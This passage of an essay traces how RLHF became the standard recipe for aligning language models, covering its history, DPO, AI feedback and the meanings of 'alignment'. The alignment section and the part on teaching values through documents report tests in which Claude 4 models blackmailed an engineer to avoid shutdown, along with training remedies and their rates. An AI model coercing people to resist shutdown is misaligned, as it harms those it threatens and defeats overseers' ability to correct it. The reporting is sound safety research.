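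In October 2025 arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would consider computer science reviews only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. According to the news site 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of reviews a month and complained that some were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Surveys accepted under the new rule may carry more weight, but it came too late to affect how the surveys of 2023 and 2024 presented RLHF.

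Timing is a further obstacle. The citation model needs a record of a paper's citations before the review, and in McMahan and McFarland's data citations tended to peak around the fifth year after publication. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Review articles as windows into Knowledge accumulation*, found that 4,315 AI reviews in a database of journals most often cited work two or three years old. Preprint surveys can be much quicker. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, counted more than five surveys of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, within about a month, when interest in it had been surging for only a few months. If a survey appears in a paper's first year, the model has almost no earlier trend to compare with later citations. The network method covers seven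 years on either side, so it could not give a full answer for the 2022 InstructGPT paper until 2029.

There are so many surveys that it is difficult to identify the influence of any one of them. Under the model's scaling, a paper cited in 31 reviews would count as five units, and the average coefficient would predict 45% fewer citations. Few papers in the data had even two reviews, however, so there is little support for extending the formula that far. Authors can also revise preprints, adding references or reorganising sections, so a survey may have no single date that separates "before" from "after". Lin and colleagues favour replacing fixed surveys with continuously updated ones.

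Machine learning researchers also publish much of their work at conferences, while McMahan and McFarland's database covers journals. In their model, the predicted loss after a review was larger for papers that mainly cited work in that database. This weakly suggests that the loss might be smaller in a field that relies on conference papers and preprints.

Other features of alignment research could make surveys more influential than the Annual Reviews results suggest. McMahan and McFarland argue that reviews matter most when a specialty is young and its members have not yet agreed on what it is, which fits language model alignment around 2022 and 2023. The volume of new papers also gives newcomers a strong reason to start from a survey. Surveys may also reach people outside research. Clancy reports that policy documents cite reviews about 1.8 times as often as they cite ordinary articles,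 and this influence would not show up in academic citations to the original papers.

Dozens of uninvited surveys might also influence a field as much as one authoritative review if they all select the same papers, because readers would find those papers in every survey they consulted. Lin and colleagues compared computer-science surveys on similar topics and found that the overlap in their references rose from under 40% before 2022 to over 60% afterwards. They suspect that authors using language models to write surveys are drawing on the same prominent papers. But the samples were small and none concerned alignment specifically, and independent authors would also cite the same papers if a few really did dominate a topic.

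If the exemplar account holds for alignment, the papers that gained most from surveys should be those that already linked separate groups, such as researchers in reinforcement learning, language modelling and AI safety. The main RLHF papers are obvious candidates, and co-citation data from before the first surveys could show whether they linked these groups.

The study offers less support for the idea that surveys deprived other approaches of attention. Its networks contain only papers that a review cites, so they can't show what happens to work that reviewers leave out. Taken at face value, the citation model suggests that a typical paper gets more citations if no review mentions it. An approach missing from the surveys could still suffer if newcomers never learned about it. To detect that, researchers would have to track the people who might have worked on the approach as well as the citations.

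## How RLHF became the standard recipe

Comparing dates is a simpler way to check the causal claim than modeling citations. If laboratories had settled on RLHF before the first surveys of language model alignment appeared, the surveys can't have started the trend, though they may have spread it or standardized how people describe it.

### From a research agenda to simulated robots

Researchers were training software on human judgements well before 2016. In TAMER, a 2008 method that Lambert counts among the first to resemble modern RLHF, a person repeatedly scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of those scores. By 2013, years before the basic idea became widely known, there was enough work on learning from comparisons for Wirth and Fürnkranz to publish a preliminary survey of it.

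*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems about accidents in machine learning, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. One was scalable oversight, which arises because nobody has time to inspect the office in detail after every training attempt. The paper suggested training a model to predict the reward from a small number of careful evaluations and using its predictions the rest of the time. It also proposed experiments, beginning with simple control tasks in which the agent is shown its reward in only 10% of attempts, followed by Atari games and perhaps robot locomotion with a person supplying the rewards.

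That paper was partly a review. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a survey and taxonomy of 170 papers. It could be an example of a review starting the trend, although it listed reward prediction as one option among several and its discussion drew heavily on an informal essay that one of its authors had already written. Two of its authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then helped run experiments of this kind themselves. The review may have drawn other people to the topic, but Amodei and Christiano didn't find it that way.

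In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then trained a reward model on the answers. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent beat the ordinary method at a driving game but never got past the first level of Q\*bert.

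In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. There was no obvious way to write a reward function for a backflip. Christiano and colleagues said their basic approach was not new and their contribution was to scale it up. The closest earlier work had dealt with much smaller problems, such as continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom.

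Within reinforcement learning, this formulation became a reference point independently of surveys of language models. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, sets out the same framework and formula for predicting people's choices.

### From games to text

In 2019, OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text. For stylistic tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 choices were enough. People preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

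Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences and skipping irrelevant opening text. The hired labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the output of a rule that copied the first three sentences. This may be because labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, they agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among the researchers and 25% for random guessing.

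Lambert credits this work with formalising many terms and components that RLHF still uses, including the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most of the method was therefore in place by September 2019, although it performed poorly on the harder task.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of the problem by training their labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room and monitoring agreement, which reached 77% on choices between two summaries. They also used larger models and collected comparisons in big batches. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from the feedback models writing longer summaries,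 but adjusting for length lowered their scores by only about five percentage points.

By the end of 2021, several people who had worked on these papers were at a new company, Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared simple ways of making a model "helpful, honest, and harmless". The simplest was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, which improved large models' behaviour with almost no loss of ability. They also compared training models to imitate good examples with training them to rank answers. Ranking did much better when answers varied by degree in quality, as summaries do, but had little advantage when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails a test.

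The study by Askell and colleagues is the nearest thing in the early record to a laboratory weighing the options. However, they tested how well models could recognise good answers and didn't train a model by reinforcement learning. They expected reinforcement learning to work roughly in proportion to how well the models ranked answers, and cited the 2020 summarisation results as a demonstration.

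### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

From January 2021, OpenAI offered customers early InstructGPT models, trained only on demonstrations. A year later, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the service through which other businesses use its models. OpenAI called this the first application of its alignment research to a product and named RLHF as the core technique. According to a footnote, the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one described. The full paper followed on 4 March 2022.

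Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their labellers preferred answers from the smallest model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

Those results overstate the benefit of RLHF, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. A better baseline is a 175-billion-parameter model given only the first step, fine-tuning on demonstrations. Labellers preferred the full InstructGPT model to it about 73% of the time, so the labellers' comparisons and reinforcement learning clearly added to what demonstrations had achieved. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the only way to get this benefit from the comparisons.

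The results also depend on the judges. OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Usually only one person judged each training comparison. But a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it is unlikely that the model had just learned the tastes of a few people. InstructGPT also invented information less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (21% of the time, against 41%), but it was no better on standard tests of social bias.

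RLHF also needed little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The two steps together used about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining, not counting experimental runs, and the labellers' pay was a separate expense. The paper argues that developers may reject an alignment method that makes models worse at other tasks, so it was good news that RLHF could avoid most of this "alignment tax".

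OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the announcement, which Lambert quotes, the company said it had used RLHF with "the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in how it collected data. Lambert writes that RLHF enabled ChatGPT's massive success and that by early 2023 it accounted for much of the interest in how to train a model after pretraining. The first claim is hard to test because ChatGPT's conversational interface and free public access may also have contributed to its success. But the announcement gave everyone trying to copy ChatGPT the name of a method and a paper describing it.

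### Who had adopted RLHF by 2023

The leading laboratories were already using RLHF before ChatGPT. In 2022, Anthropic used it on the dialogue models that led to Claude, and DeepMind used it for Sparrow, a dialogue model, and GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotations. InstructGPT was also becoming a standard tool for other researchers. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, posted in April 2022, tested how well GPT-3 and InstructGPT models could revise text in response to written criticism, which the project used as an alternative to ranking answers.

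According to Lambert, the open-source models of early 2023, such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Dolly, were instead fine-tuned on example answers, many of them written by other models, to imitate ChatGPT's behaviour. People commonly thought this was enough for alignment, and many companies doubted that they needed RLHF. Open projects also couldn't afford the human data, which might cost $100,000 to $1 million.

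In Lambert's account, direct preference optimisation (DPO) changed their minds. This method, posted in May 2023, trains a model directly on comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It had little effect at first. In the autumn, developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each training step, and released successful models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Soon any good model was expected to include training on preferences. Lambert worked on both of those models, so his account is well informed but not detached.

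The original three-step recipe had therefore won at the leading laboratories by the end of 2022, while many open projects skipped it and later adopted a close relative. The first surveys appeared between these two developments:

| Date | Methods and products | Surveys and overviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | | Preliminary survey of learning from preferences |
| June 2016 | | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, part review and part agenda |
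| June 2017 | RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games | |
| September 2019 | RLHF on GPT-2 | |
| September 2020 | RLHF for summaries | |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default on OpenAI's API | |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT paper | |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | | Overview of language models for cyber-defence, with a description of InstructGPT |
| May 2023 | DPO | Survey by Fernandes and others of feedback methods for language models |
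| July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, trained with RLHF | Survey of RLHF's open problems |
| Autumn 2023 | First successful DPO models | Alignment survey by Ji and colleagues |

The title of the July 2023 survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests that RLHF was already important enough by then to warrant a detailed list of its faults.

The gap in the right-hand column depends on what counts as a survey. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Kenton and others that catalogues the ways misaligned language models can behave badly. It is a review of sorts and came before InstructGPT, but it is organised around problems rather than a training method.

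### Why the laboratories chose it

Surveys came too late to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, so something else must have. The easiest cause to document is the movement of staff between laboratories, because it shows in author lists. Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both the robot experiments and the GPT-2 experiments at OpenAI, and both co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 paper. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT before moving to Anthropic. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper while at DeepMind and co-led the InstructGPT team at OpenAI.

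People who had spent years developing RLHF took their skills and their confidence in it to new employers, so we can't treat the three companies' choice of RLHF as three independent judgments. A different group might have spent those years on another method, so some path dependence is plausible.

Still, those people had evidence that RLHF worked. The 2020 summarisation results showed it working on a real task, and Anthropic's researchers cited them as a reason to expect that learning from preferences would work. The InstructGPT results were stronger and came from real customers' requests. It is difficult to separate the effects of good results and shared staff on RLHF's adoption, because the people who moved had also seen the method work at first hand.

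Released code and data probably mattered less at this stage. The code that Ziegler and colleagues published worked only with a small model of 124 million parameters. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, enough to be useful for research on summaries but not to build a general assistant. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complain that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Open projects were among the last to train on preferences, although they should have adopted RLHF early if open resources had been decisive. When they did start, UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons labelled by an AI model instead of people, was important to their progress.

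RLHF was a speciality of a few laboratories until ChatGPT's commercial success gave companies everywhere a reason to learn about it. Even then, many developers first tried cheaper ways to get the same behaviour. They took up preference training after models trained that way had given better results, which suggests that performance contributed to its adoption as well as ChatGPT's success.

### Tools and assumptions from control theory

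RLHF also suited tools that these researchers already had. Christiano and colleagues noted that once a model predicts the reward, the rest is a traditional reinforcement learning problem, and they used existing algorithms with settings already known to work. From 2019, the language-model papers used an algorithm called PPO. Its lead developer, John Schulman, co-authored both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the InstructGPT paper. This fit with existing tools helps explain why RLHF developed at a company with strong expertise in reinforcement learning. It explains less well the spread to open projects, which preferred DPO because it avoided reinforcement learning.

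Lambert and colleagues trace the optimisation methods in RLHF to control theory, whose assumptions don't all hold for human preferences. In control theory, engineers might want a machine to complete a movement using as little energy as possible. A goal like that has a definite best solution, and the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Neither is true of people's preferences about text, which change over time and depend on how the choices appear on the screen. A labeller's standards may also shift after hundreds of comparisons, though the training treats each comparison as independent.

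RLHF also assumes that each answer can be given a single score. In economics, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern supports such a score for one person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, but not for a group. Lambert and colleagues point to well-known results in voting theory showing that no method of combining preferences can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. Their argument is historical and conceptual, so they identify where RLHF might fail but do not measure how often it does.

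Lambert and colleagues also note that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from the way someone behaves and is closely related to training a reward model. They put this down mainly to the engineering path by which a stable version of RLHF emerged, which would make it a small case of path dependence. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues did give a reason for not using inverse reinforcement learning, which was that people can't demonstrate some behaviours, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. That reason is weaker for text, because people can write good answers themselves, as OpenAI's contractors did. Nobody seems to have reconsidered the choice when RLHF moved from robots to language.

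These assumptions were part of RLHF by 2019 at the latest, so surveys written in 2023 could repeat or criticise them but didn't introduce them.

### The room left for reviews

Surveys of language-model alignment are very unlikely to have started the trend toward RLHF. The companies that mattered most chose RLHF before the surveys existed, for reasons that are mostly visible in their papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the review most likely to have been a starting point, but its influence on RLHF is hard to distinguish from that of its authors.

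Reviews could more plausibly have helped spread the method. In 2023, open-source developers, university groups and smaller companies were still undecided about it, and many newcomers must have been looking for an introduction. Lambert mentions algorithms, datasets and successful models in his account of how open projects came to adopt preference training, but no surveys. However, he wasn't looking for their influence, and a developer who learned about the field from a survey might never say so. Interviews with people who entered the field that year and reading lists from university courses could help show whether reviews played a part.

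The most likely role of reviews was in settling how people describe RLHF, though OpenAI's own descriptions came first. OpenAI had used the word "aligning" in the title of its InstructGPT announcement and published a clear diagram of the three steps. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, an overview from March 2023, reproduces this diagram from the InstructGPT paper. It also calls the reward model a "censor" and abbreviates the method as "RFHF", so not everyone was evidently using the same vocabulary yet. Later surveys may have helped to standardise it.

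The influence of review articles would be easiest to detect where their descriptions no longer match practice. By late 2023, open projects were training on preferences without a reward model, and developers have since added forms of reinforcement learning that reward answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If surveys kept presenting the three steps of 2022 as the way to align a model, and newcomers kept describing the field that way, the surveys would explain the newcomers' view more plausibly than the laboratories' own practice would.

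## What "alignment" came to mean, and whether RLHF is one paradigm

To judge whether reviews helped make RLHF the default meaning of "alignment", it helps to know what else the word can mean. Researchers use it in at least four senses:

- pursuing human values in general
- doing what the user intends
- giving the answers that raters prefer
- having gone through a certain stage of training

A model that gives polite, correct cooking advice after RLHF is aligned in all four senses, but the senses can conflict. In an example from *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a user asks for an anthrax recipe and intends to get one, but human values call for a refusal. Raters may also prefer a long, confident answer to a short one that is at least as helpful, which Lambert gives as an example of over-optimisation. A model can also behave badly after the usual training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn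 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which were trained with RLHF, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

### How papers move between the senses

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, first describe the alignment problem as making a model's outputs reflect "human values, preferences, and intention". Soon afterwards they call RLHF the "de facto standard" for aligning models with "human preferences", leaving out values and intention. They add that RLHF turns "the abstract goal of alignment into a tractable optimization problem", which is true only if raters' preferences can stand in for values and intention.

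The shift is also common outside surveys. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* opens with models that "conform to human values", then defines alignment as following people's "requests, preferences, and values", and titles its part on methods "alignment to human preferences". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, says that training on instructions improves "alignment with user intent" and presents DPO as a way to "align with human preferences".

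The training-stage sense is clearest in the LIMA paper, which Lambert quotes. According to LIMA, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment then shows it which of the many formats it has seen to use in its replies to people. Here "alignment" means whatever training comes after pretraining, and it mainly affects style. A few thousand good examples might be enough to teach a style, but few people would say they are enough to instill human values.

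These examples show that the shift happens, but not how often. The shift can be reasonable, because developers need something they can measure and nobody can measure human values directly. But readers may take evidence that a model is aligned in one sense as evidence that it is aligned in another. For example, the labellers' preference for InstructGPT is only indirect evidence about users' intentions, and even weaker evidence about human values.

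### The "empty signifier" argument

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) explains the appeal of the word "alignment" with the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups fill with their own. Almost everyone can support "alignment with human values" because the phrase doesn't commit them to anything specific.

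To collect training data, developers must replace a vague idea of alignment with specific decisions about what raters should judge, what the terms in the instructions mean and who the raters are. Kirk and colleagues argue that these choices favour particular people, such as a company's staff or a small group of workers in the United States. If the company then describes the result as alignment with human values, the preferences of a particular group appear to be everyone's.

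To make the choices visible, they sort datasets by two questions. The first is whether raters judge a broad quality, such as which answer is "better", or specific traits, such as honesty. The second is whether the developers prescribe what the terms mean or let each rater decide, which Kirk and colleagues call the "descriptive" approach. Their examples include:

| | Broad quality | Specific traits |
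|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of summaries | Comparisons for WebGPT, OpenAI's model for answering questions with a web browser |
| Descriptive | Internet users' votes on which of two chatbots answered better | Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness |

The Anthropic dataset is specific because Anthropic named the traits it wanted, and descriptive because it chose not to define them and let the workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". The summary dataset is the reverse, because OpenAI asked only which summary was best but gave its labellers detailed guidance on what makes a summary good.

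Both companies used these comparisons for RLHF, so the same method can serve quite different aims. A standard reward model treats all disagreement between raters as noise. Disagreement suggests a mistake when raters have detailed instructions, but it may show that they value different things when they are given no definitions.

Kirk and colleagues classified the datasets by their own reading and accept that the boundaries are imperfect. Calling alignment "empty" may also be too strong, because they list many rival interpretations of it, including people's goals, their stated or idealised preferences and the avoidance of harm. The word has too many meanings, which clear definitions could fix.

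A vague shared word can also help people cooperate. Kirk and colleagues themselves describe empty signifiers as "rallying disparate individuals around abstract ideas". For example, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, by Nicholas Caputo, compares aligning a model with the way judges apply rules and precedents to new cases, and Caputo later began working with machine-learning researchers on the subject. The comparison would have made little sense if "alignment" had meant only training on raters' choices.

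The two views are compatible, since Kirk and colleagues don't ask anyone to give up the word "alignment". They want people who build datasets to state what they are measuring and who decides what it means. A vague term is more useful for naming a field than for reporting a result, because readers learn very little from "our model is better aligned" unless they know who judged it and by what standard.

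### What RLHF assumes

If one method can serve several aims, several methods might also belong to one paradigm. Whether they do depends on which features of RLHF are essential. The 2022 recipe combines five:

- People judge the model's answers.
- A single score can represent how good each answer is.
- A separate reward model learns to predict that score.
- Reinforcement learning raises the score.
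- A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Developers have since dropped each of these features in some part of their training. The methods that replaced them show which features can be removed without changing what the model learns to do.

### DPO and the same objective

DPO removes the reward model and reinforcement learning, but it starts from the same objective. Under that objective, the best possible model π\* gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability:

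π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model, r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The score is therefore β times the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In practice that term is too expensive to calculate, because the sum runs over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the reward model's loss and use the model in training, π, in place of π\*:

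loss = −log σ( β log( π(preferred|x) / π₀(preferred|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ) )

Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%, and training changes these to 3% and 2%. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.5 and 0.5, and the difference between their logarithms is log 3, or 1.10. With β at 1, this implies a 75% chance that a person will choose the preferred answer. With β at 0.1, the same change implies only 53%, so the model has to move much further from its starting point to imply 75%.

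Rafailov and colleagues prove that the prompt-only term can be left out without loss, because two sets of scores that differ only by such a term predict the same choices and lead to the same best model. If the Bradley–Terry formula is right, the model is flexible enough, and there are enough comparisons, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution.

RLHF and DPO can still produce different models in practice. RLHF keeps scoring new answers during training, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF for summaries and single-turn dialogue. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises weaknesses that later work has found in DPO. For example, the scores implied by DPO generalise less well to unfamiliar data than those of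 a separate reward model.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the starting model is good enough. If that model is 100 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one, and the preferred answer scores 1 point higher with β set to 1, the best possible model is still about 37 times as likely to give the rejected answer. DPO can reduce its loss while the model goes on favouring the rejected answer. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's best model favours it too, so the example mainly shows a weakness in the objective that the two methods share. They suggest that the methods may still differ in training, because DPO's corrections may become too weak to make the model favour the preferred answer.

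### Replacing the human judge

AI feedback removes a different part of RLHF, the human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles for a language model to apply. As Lambert describes it, the model first criticises and revises its own answers using a principle, and developers fine-tune it on the revised versions. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the rest of RLHF goes ahead as usual with these choices in place of human ones.

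The training objective stays the same, but people no longer judge each pair of answers. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. In his view, human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, and AI judgements are the opposite. Companies still pay for human data. Kirk and colleagues point out that some of Anthropic's early written instructions asked whether an answer was "harmful" or "unethical" without defining either word, which left the AI judge to interpret them.

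Developers can also combine AI feedback with DPO. UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled dataset that helped open projects catch up, was widely used this way. A model trained like this gets neither reinforcement learning nor direct human feedback, although people may still call it a product of RLHF. Like InstructGPT, it is trained on comparisons that serve the same objective.

Training with rewards from checkable answers departs further from the original form of RLHF. It keeps reinforcement learning but needs no human comparisons and usually no reward model. If a model is asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, for example, a program checks its answer and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the program can run a set of tests. Developers have the model attempt each problem several times, train it to make the successful attempts more likely, and repeat. Lambert reports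 that many developers also dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a correct-answer check is harder to exploit than a reward model.

DPO keeps RLHF's preference data but drops reinforcement learning. Training with checkable rewards is a larger change because it keeps reinforcement learning but replaces what people like with what a program can verify. This may serve a user who wants a correct proof, but it doesn't teach a model whether to help someone make anthrax.

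Rubrics fall between the two, because some of their criteria are almost as easy to check as a sum while others are still matters of taste. If a user requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, a rubric might require exactly five items, from different cultures, and engaging language. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the result becomes the reward for reinforcement learning.

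### Teaching values through documents

The hardest method to fit into a single paradigm is training on documents that explain how a model should behave and why. Anthropic has published one such document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and describes it as having "a crucial role in our training process".

Kutasov and colleagues tested this kind of training after the blackmail results. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, most of which was RLHF data from ordinary chats. None of it showed the model using tools to act on its own. They suggest that in such unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in science fiction.

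The first remedy was to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour in three kinds of test scenario, but only from 22% to 15%. Using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training to select the examples worked even less well. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

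In another dataset, users described their own ethical problems and the AI, which faced no dilemma itself, gave careful advice based on the constitution. This brought the rate down to about 1% with 3 million tokens, roughly a twenty-eighth of what the earlier approach had needed for the same result. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

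In separate experiments, the researchers used next-token prediction, as in pretraining, to train models on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This stage uses no comparisons, scores or reward model, so it has little in common with RLHF. But Kutasov and colleagues state that their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training", and they used the methods alongside RL. The constitution isn't confined to documents either. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from one company's models and tests, so it doesn't show how well the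 approach would work elsewhere.

### Which paradigm prevailed

The table sets out what each method keeps from the 2022 recipe, using Constitutional AI as the example of AI feedback:

| Method | Who or what judges answers | Score for each answer | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | Stays close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF in 2022 | People | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
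| DPO | People or an AI model | Implied | No | No | Yes, through the loss |
| AI feedback | An AI model, using principles written by people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable rewards | A program | Yes, often just right or wrong | Usually not | Yes | Often not |
| Documents about values | Nobody | No | No | Only in later stages | No explicit penalty |

If the paradigm is the whole 2022 recipe, it was standard only briefly. Many open projects skipped it, and Meta switched from RLHF for Llama 2 to DPO for Llama 3.

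A very broad definition has the opposite problem. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that RLHF, Constitutional AI and several other approaches all rely on "optimizing toward a fixed formal value-object", such as a reward function or a set of principles. By that standard, one paradigm may well still prevail, but it would include assistance games, in which an AI system treats people's goals as unknown and tries to infer them. Assistance games are among the alternatives that RLHF supposedly displaced, and a definition that groups them with RLHF can't be used to show that RLHF crowded them out.

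It is more useful to define the paradigm by its shared objective, which is to learn from comparisons which answers are better and make those answers more likely without moving too far from the starting model. This definition covers the 2022 recipe, DPO and Constitutional AI's use of AI feedback. The paradigm prevailed from late 2023, when open projects took up preference training, until the end of 2024, when reasoning models trained on checkable rewards became prominent.

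By 2026, RLHF was no longer the standard approach across all of training, though it remained standard for one part. Lambert writes that RLHF still dominates the stage that fits models to people's preferences, but that most current innovation is in checkable rewards and related methods. Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, then train one final model to match them all. The leading companies don't publish their full training methods, so this account relies heavily on reports about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

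Srivastava and Aggarwal conclude that RLHF "remains dominant for alignment", and credit checkable rewards with improving reasoning. Their conclusion about RLHF is nearly true by definition if "alignment" means the stage that fits a model to people's preferences. But if it means acting on human values in unfamiliar situations, Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 suggests that RLHF on ordinary chats was not enough.

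## How the surveys of alignment describe the field

Srivastava and Aggarwal surveyed reinforcement learning, so RLHF was bound to have a large place in their account of alignment. People surveying alignment itself had more choice. Some surveys published in 2023 started from the problem and others from the method, and they would have given a newcomer very different ideas of the field.

### Nine surveys compared

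Five of the surveys in the comparison below date from 2023. *A Survey of Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, covers language models in general and gives alignment one section. *Large Language Model Alignment*, by Shen, Jin and colleagues, and the survey by Ji and colleagues cover alignment as a whole. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, by Kirk, Bean and colleagues, reviews 95 papers on human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Stephen Casper and 31 others, catalogues the faults of RLHF.

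Two more surveys are from 2024. Chaudhari and colleagues analyse RLHF, and *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* covers methods that reduce the need for human supervision. The last two, from 2025, are Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey and *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, which covers changing a model's behaviour without further training.

The sample is small and non-random, and it favours well-known surveys. The coding is one reader's judgement. The space column measures the share of each survey that covers learning from human preferences, including reward models and substitutes such as DPO. For Shen and Ji, this is a share of the main text's pages, counted from the first page of one section to the first page of the next. The count excludes anything these two surveys file under scalable oversight, even if it is closely related to RLHF. Including such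 material would add a page or two to each. For Zhao, the figure is a share of the words in the alignment section only. The coding for surveys on narrower topics relies on their own summaries, and a dash marks a point that those summaries leave open.

The column on other approaches covers six. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In amplification and recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people with tasks they couldn't judge alone. The others are assistance games, inverse reinforcement learning and agent foundations, which is mathematical work on idealised agents.

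| Survey | What alignment means | Main categories | Space for RLHF and its relatives | Other approaches | States limits of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023, version of March 2026 | Acting in line with human expectations | Criteria, human feedback, RLHF, alignment without RLHF | About 90% of the alignment section | None of the six | Yes, mostly practical ones |
| Casper and colleagues, July 2023 | Matching human goals | Problems with feedback, reward model and training; wider safety measures; governance | Nearly all | Further measures to complement RLHF | Yes, as its main subject |
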